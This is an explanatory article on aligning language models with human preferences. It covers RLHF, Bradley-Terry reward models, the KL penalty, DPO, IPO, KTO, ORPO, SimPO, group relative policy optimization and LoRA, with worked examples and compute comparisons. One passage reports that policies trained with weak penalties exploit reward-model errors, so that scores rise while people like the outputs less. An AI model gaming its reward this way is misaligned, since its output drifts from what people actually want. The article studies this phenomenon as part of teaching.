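# Aligning language models with diverse human preferences at low computing cost

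## What does it mean to align a language model with human preferences?

Preference alignment trains a language model on human judgments of its responses, so that it produces responses people prefer. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Pretraining gives a model fluency and wide knowledge, but continuing a text is different from answering the person who typed it. Fortune (2022) reported that OpenAI's GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well produce more phrases like the request.

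Developers usually begin to close this gap with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on good answers that people have written. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the training loss for this method does not distinguish a made-up fact from an unusual choice of synonym. Good answers also take skill and time to write, and choosing the better of two answers is often easier. The best-known method that uses such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a scoring model to the choices and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF within a wider family called preference fine-tuning, which also includes direct preference optimization (DPO) and other methods that don't use a separate scoring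 model.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of inferring a goal from comparisons instead of numerical rewards to two independent papers from 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to deep neural networks that played Atari games and moved simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions was enough, and a simulated robot learned a backflip from about an hour of human time. After some early experiments with text by others, Stiennon and colleagues used the method in 2020 to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied it to the full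 range of requests that customers sent to GPT-3. Labelers preferred the output of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3 with 175 billion. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini were all trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and programming, developers now also train on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs the code's tests, and they use preferences where no such check exists.

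### From a prompt to a comparison

One of the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues used shows how the pipeline works. In it, a 20-year-old man says he has his first ever date tomorrow, with a girl he met at a festival, and they are going to cycle to the beach. He is nervous and would like tips. The task is to summarise the post in fewer than 48 tokens.

Alignment starts from a reference model, which has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on summaries. The model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Researchers call a language model in this role a policy, written π(y | x). Sampling from it twice gives two different summaries. (Stiennon and colleagues also used summaries from later policies and summaries written by Reddit users.) Suppose one summary covers the date, the beach and what to bring. The other adds that this is his first date ever, that they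 will cycle there, and that he is nervous. A labeler, instructed to judge how faithfully each summary conveys the post to someone who cannot see it, picks the second.

Each entry in the dataset is a triple of the prompt, the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l. It does not record how much better the chosen response was or why it was chosen. Standard training also does not use information about who made the choice. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 such comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues sped up the work by having labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

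### From comparisons to a score

To learn from the triples, one needs an assumption about how choices arise. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Each response has a score r(x, y), and the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 5 more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues likened the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

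Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten points to the score of every response to the same prompt changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure each user's utility for a response on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, and use a second number, η (β in their notation), for how sharply choices follow utilities. The chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ is then σ(η · (u(y₁) − u(y₂))). At η = 1, a person who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 still picks the second 27% of the time. At η = 5, this happens less than 1% of the time. A score r fitted to a single person's choices includes this factor, so it estimates η times the person's utility.

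The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs one number in place of a word. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If the reward model scores the chosen summary of the beach post one point higher than the rejected one, this comparison contributes a loss of 0.31. If it scores the rejected summary one point higher, the loss is 1.31, and the update moves the two scores towards the order the labeler chose. After training on many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score summaries that no person has read.

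### From the score to a policy

In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The quantity to maximise, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

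with prompts drawn from a dataset and responses from the policy π. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the two part. A response that the policy has made ten times as likely as before adds 2.3β to the penalty whenever it comes up.

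Without the penalty, the policy would learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with progressively weaker penalties and asked people to compare their summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy's output close to such text. The penalty also helps keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering.

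This objective has an exact solution. Divide it by −β, so that the task becomes to minimise the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Then define a new distribution,

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it in turns the quantity to minimise into KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The second part does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore π_opt: the reference model, with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β).

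The aligned model's odds of writing one response rather than another are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(score gap/β). As a simplified example, suppose the reference model can write only the two summaries of the beach post. It writes the fuller one with probability 20%, and the fuller one scores one point higher.

| β | Probability of the fuller summary after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
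| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

The parameter β sets how much reward it takes to move the policy away from what the reference model would have written. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model. When β is small, a modest difference in reward almost entirely determines which response the policy favors, even if that difference comes from an error in the reward. Some papers use the inverse of this β. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), for example, a larger β moves the policy further from the reference model.

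Computing the policy directly from the formula is impractical because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. The original pipeline therefore approaches the solution by trial and error.

### Two meanings of "better on average"

The usual claim for an aligned model is that people like its responses better on average. This can mean two different things.

Average utility is the mean, over all users, of how much each values a response. For a policy, we also average over the responses it gives. Gölz and colleagues regard a high average utility as a minimal requirement for a model that serves people who differ, since a policy could satisfy it and still treat some of them badly. Nobody observes utilities directly, so experiments instead report a win rate, which is how often judges prefer the policy's response to one from a chosen opponent. In the work of Stiennon and colleagues, people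 preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. InstructGPT's largest version won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, but 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The win rate therefore depends on the opponent. It also depends on the judges, who for InstructGPT were paid labelers guessing what the people who wrote the prompts had wanted.

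A win rate measures how often people prefer a response but reflects little of how strongly they prefer it. In an invented population, 60% of users value response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.4, while the other 40% value A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. The average utility is 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B, but if choices follow a logistic curve with η = 10, A wins 53% of comparisons. The minority's preference is four times as strong as the majority's, but each person's choice can count for at most one win because the curve flattens at 100%.

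*Preference learning made easy* (2025) still defends the win rate, arguing that some form of it is the only evaluation based on preference data alone. It also notes that average reward amounts to a transformed win rate if the Bradley-Terry model holds, so the choice of measure would matter little in a population with one shared score. In a population like the one above, however, the best response depends on which measure is used.

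### One score for everyone

Users may want opposite things from the same prompt. A common way to describe this is to divide them into types, each a group of people assumed to share one reward function. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, write r(x, y; u) for the reward of type u and let each type follow its own Bradley-Terry model. The chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then the average of σ(r(x, y₁; u) − r(x, y₂; u)) over the types. For a single policy that has to serve everybody, they take the mean of the types' rewards as the natural target, because any other weighting would count some people more than others.

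The standard pipeline omits u, so one reward function represents the whole population. Shirali and colleagues call this the preference homogeneity assumption. The Bradley-Terry formula allows people to choose differently, but only as chance variation around a shared score. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were random, to allow for human error. That assumption is sensible when someone judging a backflip makes a mistake, but harder to defend when one reader wants a short answer and another wants a long one. Halpern and colleagues describe this approach as treating annotators as interchangeable, each giving a noisy report of the same truth.

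Differences of taste do not behave like noise of this kind. Suppose half the population scores three responses 8, 4 and 0, and the other half is indifferent between them. The first response beats the second 74% of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. Bradley-Terry scores shared by the whole population can match both figures if neighbouring responses are about 1.05 points apart. But the first response is then 2.1 points above the third, which implies that people will choose it over the third 89% of the time. The true figure is 75%, since the indifferent half chooses at random however low the other half scores the third response. More data will not correct this error. Gölz and colleagues describe the fitted score in such cases as the utility of a "mythical" user.

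Published agreement rates also don't show how much of the disagreement between labelers reflects real differences in preference. The labelers who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If all pairs of responses were equally hard to compare, people with identical tastes who each picked the better response 84% of the time would agree at that rate. So would people who never made a mistake but split 84 to 16 on every pair. Better labels or more of them would help in the first case, but in the second, developers would have to decide what to do for the 16%.

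### Low cost, robustness and faithfulness

Much of the research since InstructGPT tries to meet one of three demands. The first is to use less computing. According to Wang and colleagues, PPO-based training keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. It also has to generate new responses at every step. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train a model of 6.7 billion parameters with PPO. For Ouyang and colleagues, this stage took under 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, but twelve times as much as supervised fine-tuning. Most people who adapt a model did not pretrain it, so the comparison with fine-tuning is more relevant to them.

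Alignment should also be robust, so that training still works when some labels are wrong or when the model serves people who differ from those who labeled the data. InstructGPT's labels came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Labelers who had contributed no training data liked the model about as much as those who had, which is encouraging, although both groups came from the same vendors.

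The third demand is that the model be faithful to people whose preferences differ. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim to have met it. They considered it impossible to align one system to everyone's preferences, and they doubted that the average labeler is the right guide when a text mainly affects a minority group. The demands can also conflict. Having several people label each comparison would help catch errors and find real disagreement, but they mostly used one label per comparison because more would have cost too much.

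## How do cheaper algorithms avoid reinforcement learning?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) needs a lot of computing power, partly because it keeps up to four language models in memory. The reference model and the reward model stay frozen, while training updates the policy and the value model, which predicts future reward. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the reward model's scores are used to train both.

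A model being trained takes far more memory than a frozen one. Holding 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes about 14 GB. Training them with Adam, the usual optimizer, takes roughly 112 GB, because every parameter also needs a gradient, a high-precision copy and two running averages. If all four models are this size, PPO needs about 250 GB, not counting the intermediate results of each pass through the network.

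PPO also spends much of its time generating text. A language model can compute the probability of an existing 40-token summary in one pass because all the tokens are already there, but writing such a summary takes 40 passes, one after another. PPO needs new text at every step because its objective is an average over the policy's own responses, which change as the policy changes. Ordinary gradient descent on the reward doesn't work because picking a token is a discrete choice with no derivative. Reinforcement learning instead samples responses and makes the ones that did better than expected more likely. The value model estimates the expected reward, which serves as a baseline. Rafailov and colleagues point out that without such a baseline, the gradient could vary so much from sample to sample that learning becomes unstable.

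### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model, the value model and the sampling. Its derivation starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which gives the best policy for any reward:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

RLHF estimates r from comparisons and then searches for π. One can also use the formula in the other direction, and ask for which reward a given policy would be the best one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

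r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

This still contains Z(x), which is impractical to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both. In the subtraction it cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)).

The logistic function of this difference is the chance of the recorded choice, now written in terms of the policy alone. The loss to minimise is therefore the average of

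−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))).

The DPO loss is the loss of an ordinary reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call this replacement the implicit reward. Below, ρ(y) stands for log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), the amount by which training has changed the log-probability of a response. The implicit reward is then βρ(y), and the DPO loss is −log σ(βρ(y_w) − βρ(y_l)).

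A reward written as β log(π/π_ref) can represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can express. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. If the reference model gives every response some probability, exactly one of the rewards that differ only by such constants has this form, and it is the one for which Z(x) equals 1.

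DPO keeps RLHF's assumption of one score for everyone. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the two methods have the same best policy even when people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, as long as a best-fitting set of finite scores exists. Any error in the shared score therefore affects DPO too.

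The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(βρ(y_l) − βρ(y_w)) · [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)].

A step against this gradient makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The middle factor is the probability of the wrong choice under the current implicit rewards. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order therefore get large updates, while pairs that it already separates well get small ones. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this factor can cause the model to degenerate.

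Take the two summaries of the beach post again, and suppose that both have 40 tokens. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the recorded choice has a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. After some updates the numbers might look like this:

| | Chosen summary | Rejected summary |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −62 | −50 |
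| Log-probability under the policy | −58 | −56 |
| Change, ρ | +4 | −6 |
| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The implicit rewards are now 1 apart, which gives the recorded choice a 73% chance and a loss of 0.31. The pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default but 0.5 for summaries. With β = 0.5, the same changes would put the rewards 5 apart and the loss under 0.01, so the pair would have almost no further influence. A large β therefore keeps the policy near the reference model, because a small change is enough to bring the loss close to zero.

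Only the gap between the two changes enters the loss. If the chosen summary had become less likely by 2 and the rejected one by 12, the loss would be the same, and the lost probability would have gone to texts that nobody compared. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises DPO for this, because DPO limits how far the ratio between two responses can move from the reference model but not how far each response can. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a small example of the same problem in their own method, where the reference model spreads its probability evenly over three responses and the data compare only two of them. Infinitely many policies fit the data perfectly, because the comparisons determine the ratio between those two responses but not the probability of the third. In RLHF, the reward model would give the third response some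 score, right or wrong, and the KL penalty would apply to everything the policy writes.

In practice, DPO works much like supervised fine-tuning. The policy and the reference model each compute the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair, which takes four forward passes, and training updates only the policy. With 7 billion parameters per model, this takes about 126 GB of memory, half as much as PPO. Ideally, people would compare responses sampled from the reference model, but developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as the reference model, so that its probabilities suit the text in the data.

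### IPO: a limit on the gap

The penalty in DPO stops working when labels are unanimous. The loss, −log σ(t), keeps falling as t, the scaled reward gap between the two responses, grows. If people have sometimes chosen each response, the total loss is lowest at a finite gap. But if one response won every recorded comparison, no finite gap minimizes the loss, and the best policy gives the losing response a probability of zero for any value of β.

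Unanimity is common in small samples. Even when 80% of people prefer a response, three labelers will all choose it about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that this affects RLHF less because in practice its reward model never fits the infinite reward gap that unanimous labels imply. This underfitting helps keep the policy near the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

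They trace the problem to the scale of the rewards. The gap between two responses' Bradley-Terry scores is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other, so raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.3% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the chance of winning itself, minus the same KL penalty. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the penalty always keeps some weight. Shirali and colleagues identify this chance of winning as the Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative.

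This objective also leads to a loss on pairs, with a square in place of the logarithm:

(ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l) − 1/(2β))².

A simple case with two responses, one of which is always preferred, shows where the target 1/(2β) comes from. Against a response drawn at random from the two, the preferred response wins 75% of the time, because half the draws match it with itself and count as a coin toss. The other response wins 25% of the time. Dividing the difference, 1/2, by β gives the gap at which the gain and the penalty balance. If the reference model is equally likely to produce either response, IPO's best policy produces the preferred one 51% of the time at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO's best policy produces it 100% of the time at all three values.

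For the beach post, the gap between the two changes is 10, while the target at β = 0.1 is 5. IPO would now narrow the gap, whereas DPO would keep widening it. Some papers, such as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), give the target as 1/β, so the same β does not always mean the same target in different papers.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on artificial problems. In one problem with three possible responses, the first had beaten the other two and the second had beaten the third. DPO learned to always produce the first response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. DPO also learned to never produce a response that had only lost. The researchers expect this to be the more common case in real data, where many responses appear only once and lose. These problems had at most four responses, so the results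 confirm the mathematics but do not establish how much the difference matters for a language model.

### KTO: single labels instead of pairs

DPO and IPO both need two responses to the same prompt and a choice between them. Users of a product more often leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the only response they saw. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this kind of data. They named it Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each training example is a prompt, one response and a label, and the loss is

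λ_D · [1 − σ(β(ρ(y) − z₀))] for a desirable response, and

λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − ρ(y)))] for an undesirable one.

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average of ρ over the policy's own responses. A desirable response lowers the loss to the extent that its probability has risen more than that of a typical response. If the policy made everything of a certain kind more likely, z₀ would rise too, and the loss would not fall.

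Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy, which KTO is supposed to avoid. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the resulting values of ρ, and use zero if the average is negative. The estimate is biased but requires only one extra pass. With z₀ = 1, β = 0.1 and both weights at 1, the chosen summary of the beach post has a loss of 0.43 and the rejected one has a loss of 0.33. KTO treats the two summaries as separate examples, so either could be in the data without the other.

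The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for an imbalance between desirable and undesirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the desirable examples have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, λ_D would be 10 to 15 times λ_U. In one experiment they discarded 90% of the desirable responses, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO on the remaining data still outperformed one trained with DPO on the complete pairs. However, they made the labels from existing comparisons, calling every chosen response desirable and every rejected one undesirable. Feedback from a real product comes only from users who choose to give it, so it may be less balanced in other ways too.

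DPO gives the most weight to examples that the policy gets badly wrong, whereas KTO gives them little. KTO's logistic curve is flat at both ends, so an example has little influence when ρ is far from z₀ in either direction. This limits the damage from a wrong label, but the model may never learn from a correct label on a difficult case.

### ORPO and SimPO: no reference model

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with a side effect of fine-tuning. They trained a model with 350 million parameters only on the chosen responses from a dialogue dataset, and watched the probability of the rejected responses rise along with that of the chosen ones. Both kinds are dialogue, and the usual loss contains nothing to hold the rejected kind down. ORPO adds a term that does:

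L_SFT(y_w) − λ log σ(log(odds(y_w)/odds(y_l))).

The first part is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. The second compares the odds of the two responses, p/(1 − p), where p is the model's typical probability per token, calculated as the exponential of the average log-probability. In the example, the chosen summary averages −58/40 = −1.45 per token and the rejected one −1.40, so their odds are 0.31 and 0.33. This makes the second part 0.73 before weighting. Hong and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for their best-scoring model, which makes the total 1.45 + 0.07. Most of the update therefore comes from imitating the chosen response, and the comparison adds a small correction.

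ORPO's penalty uses odds instead of plain probabilities because the ratio of two odds varies more than the ratio of the same two probabilities. The loss can therefore fall without an extreme contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. Such a contrast might suppress useful words in a model that has not yet learned the task. With this penalty, the probability of the rejected responses fell during training, while that of the chosen responses stayed about as high as before. ORPO needs neither a reference model nor a fine-tuned model to start from, and it takes two forward passes per pair of responses, compared with four for DPO.

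Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also drops the reference model, but for another reason. In the DPO example, the policy had learned to give the chosen summary the higher implicit reward, yet it was still about seven times as likely to write the rejected one (log-probabilities of −56 and −58). DPO measures change from the reference model, while a user gets whatever the policy itself finds likely. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), the two rankings often disagree under DPO. SimPO therefore uses the policy's average log-probability per token as the reward, with the loss

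−log σ((s/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (s/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The factor s sets the scale of the reward. Papers usually call it β, although this loss has no KL penalty. The margin γ is the lead that the chosen response should have. With s = 2 and γ = 0.5, the two summaries above have a loss of 1.04, compared with 0.31 under DPO, because the chosen one is still behind. Every extra token lowers a text's total log-probability, so some correction for length is necessary. *MDPO* (2025) explains the division as a way to keep the model from drifting towards longer and worse responses. As a result, SimPO brings the reward into line with the likelihood per token, which can still rank two responses of different lengths differently from their total likelihood.

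*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that dropping the reference model saves 70 to 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. It also warns that without the reference model as an anchor, the policy is freer to drift or collapse, and that the margin and the division by length only partly prevent this. DPO can get much of the same saving. The responses in its dataset never change, so one can run the reference model over them once, store one number for each, and unload the model before training starts. *SimPO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, acknowledges in a footnote that DPO would then need no more memory than SimPO, but says that precomputing these numbers is not standard practice.

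### Group relative policy optimization

All of these losses are offline, meaning that they train the policy on a fixed set of responses. PPO is online, because it trains the policy on responses that the current policy generates. Raheja and Pochhi summarise a theoretical argument for the online approach. An offline method is guaranteed to find the best policy only if its data cover everything that any policy might write. An online method needs data that cover only what the best policy would write, because it can generate other responses and have the reward model score them. This requires the reward model to score those responses correctly.

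Group relative policy optimization is still reinforcement learning, but it trains online with less computation than PPO. It eliminates PPO's value model by normalising rewards within a group (Li, 2026, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*). The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the expected reward that the value model would otherwise have to learn.

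Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the beach post, and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 2 and 3. Subtracting the average of 2 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.71 gives −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update makes every token of the best summary more likely and every token of the worst less likely, and does not change the two average ones. As in PPO, a clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. Some earlier RLHF pipelines instead subtracted the reward of one human-written answer, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as a single-sample estimate of the baseline.

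With models of 7 billion parameters, removing the value model saves about 112 GB of memory, but the policy has to generate several responses to each prompt, and generation was already slow. The method also gives every token in a response the same credit, whereas a value model can in principle estimate which parts of the text helped. If all responses to a prompt get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

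The other models are sometimes unnecessary too. Li trained on mathematics problems with groups of four and set the KL penalty to zero, so the reference model was not needed. If a program can also check the answers, the reward model is unnecessary and only the policy remains. A program cannot check preferences about tone or length in this way, so they still require a reward model.

### Low-rank adapters

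Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory under any of these losses by training far fewer parameters. Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product corrects it. The model then uses W + c·BA, where c is a fixed constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. This limits the correction to a combination of 16 patterns. BA is zero at the start, so training begins from the original model.

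With LoRA, training needs gradients and running averages only for the adapters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduces memory use from 112 GB to little more than the 14 GB for the frozen weights, plus intermediate results. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, so DPO and KTO need no second copy of the reference model if training started from it. However, each pass still runs through the whole network, and LoRA does little to speed up generation.

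The small correction seems to be enough for preference training, although there are few direct comparisons. Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model both ways and tested it on school mathematics. With DPO, it scored 14.4% after full training and 16.0% with adapters of rank 16, a difference within the variation between runs. With SimPO, it scored 6.9% either way. This is a weak test, because most of the errors at that size came from answers in the wrong format. In a comparison with more normal scores, Ethayarajh and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, after supervised fine-tuning and KTO, solved 60.2% of problems from the same benchmark with full training and 60.0% with adapters.

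### What each method needs

The table lists the requirements of each method in its standard form, without adapters or stored reference probabilities.

| Method | Models that learn | Frozen models | Generation during training | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model | Yes | Pairs for the reward model, then prompts |
| Group relative policy optimization | Policy | Reference model, reward model | Yes, several responses per prompt | Pairs for the reward model, then prompts; or prompts with checkable answers |
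| DPO | Policy | Reference model | No | Pairs |
| IPO | Policy | Reference model | No | Pairs |
| KTO | Policy | Reference model | No | Single responses labeled desirable or undesirable |
| ORPO | Policy | None | No | Pairs, with no earlier fine-tuning |
| SimPO | Policy | None | No | Pairs |

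## How much computing do they save, and what is lost?

DPO takes about a third as much computing as PPO when both train the same model on the same hardware. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of 170,000 human comparisons of dialogue replies. It ran every method on four H100 GPUs and left the shared supervised fine-tuning out of the comparison. The win rates below show how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's response to that of the fine-tuned model it started from.

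| Method | Reward model (GPU-hours) | Policy (GPU-hours) | Total (GPU-hours) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 84.4% |
| Ultra-DPO | 0 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 87.8% |
| Group relative policy optimization | 12.5 | 18.1 | 30.6 | 81.6% |
| PPO | 12.5 | 45.6 | 58.1 | 79.8% |

The researchers' own method, Ultra-DPO, adds online training to DPO. It used about 49% more computing than DPO, 8.9% less than group relative policy optimization, and 52% less than PPO.

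The whole difference in computing between DPO and group relative policy optimization comes from the reward model. Training the policy took about 18 GPU-hours with either method, even though group relative policy optimization, which is online, had to generate four responses to each prompt. A developer who already had a suitable reward model would therefore have saved no computing by choosing DPO. However, the responses were at most 256 tokens long and were generated with software built for speed, so the result could differ for models that write thousands of tokens.

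These totals also leave out the computing used to search for good settings. The ranges that He and colleagues list allow 15 combinations for PPO, 24 for DPO and 100 for Ultra-DPO, which has two penalty strengths to choose. A thorough search could easily use more computing than the difference between any two methods in the table.

Li measured a wider gap for small models. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 0.33 GPU-hours with DPO and 2.8 with group relative policy optimization. Dropping the reference model saved little time. With low-rank adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO, which has no reference model, took about 330 minutes, while IPO took 335 and DPO 360. IPO and DPO run the same passes through the network, so differences of this size probably have little to do with the loss function.

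### The cost of making the data

None of these figures for DPO include the computing needed to make the preference pairs. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much computing it takes to make new data for a particular model. They had Mistral-7B write four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model then scored every response for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and a fourth checked for flaws. Yao and colleagues kept a response only if all three scores were high or all three were low. They then trained Mistral-7B with KTO on the 1,871 responses that remained out of 54,236.

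The whole process took 13.8 hours of A100 time: 6.4 for generating responses, 6.8 for scoring them and 0.6 for training. DPO on 10,000 ready-made pairs took 2.0 hours. Part of this gap exists because the DPO figure leaves out the work of producing and rating the responses in those pairs. Developers can reuse the filtered responses with other losses, but each new model needs its own set.

The results were better for Mistral than for Llama 3.1 8B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades answers from 1 to 10, Mistral scored 7.41 before training, 7.08 after DPO on the ready-made pairs and 7.50 after training on the filtered responses. DPO on just 742 pairs built from the filtered responses reached 7.35, so for this model the choice of data mattered more than the number of pairs. Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.80 with the same procedure and 7.85 without it.

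### What offline training loses

DPO is cheap because it never samples from the policy, but this also means that it learns nothing directly about the responses users will get. He and colleagues show this by writing the aims of DPO and RLHF as sums of the same quantity,

π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))].

In RLHF, the sum runs over every response the policy might write, while in DPO it runs over only the two responses in each labeled pair. The two summaries of the beach post had log-probabilities of −58 and −56 after training, so the policy would produce either of them word for word about once in 2 × 10²⁴ attempts. DPO changes the summaries users see only to the extent that the network generalises from those two.

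RLHF trains on new responses with labels estimated by a reward model, while DPO trains on actual human labels for responses collected before training.

He and colleagues tested this account on HH-RLHF. They measured how often DPO's implicit reward ranked the human-preferred response higher in pairs held out from training. As the policy moved further from the reference model, this accuracy kept rising, while the win rate of the policy's own responses peaked and then fell. A developer who monitored only the accuracy would miss the peak. Finding it requires generating responses and having someone judge them, which brings back some of the work that DPO avoids.

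With group relative policy optimization, the reward and the win rate rose together throughout the range tested. DPO still reached higher win rates at a similar KL divergence when the policy was close to the reference model. This fits the idea that true labels are more useful while the policy still produces text similar to that in the dataset.

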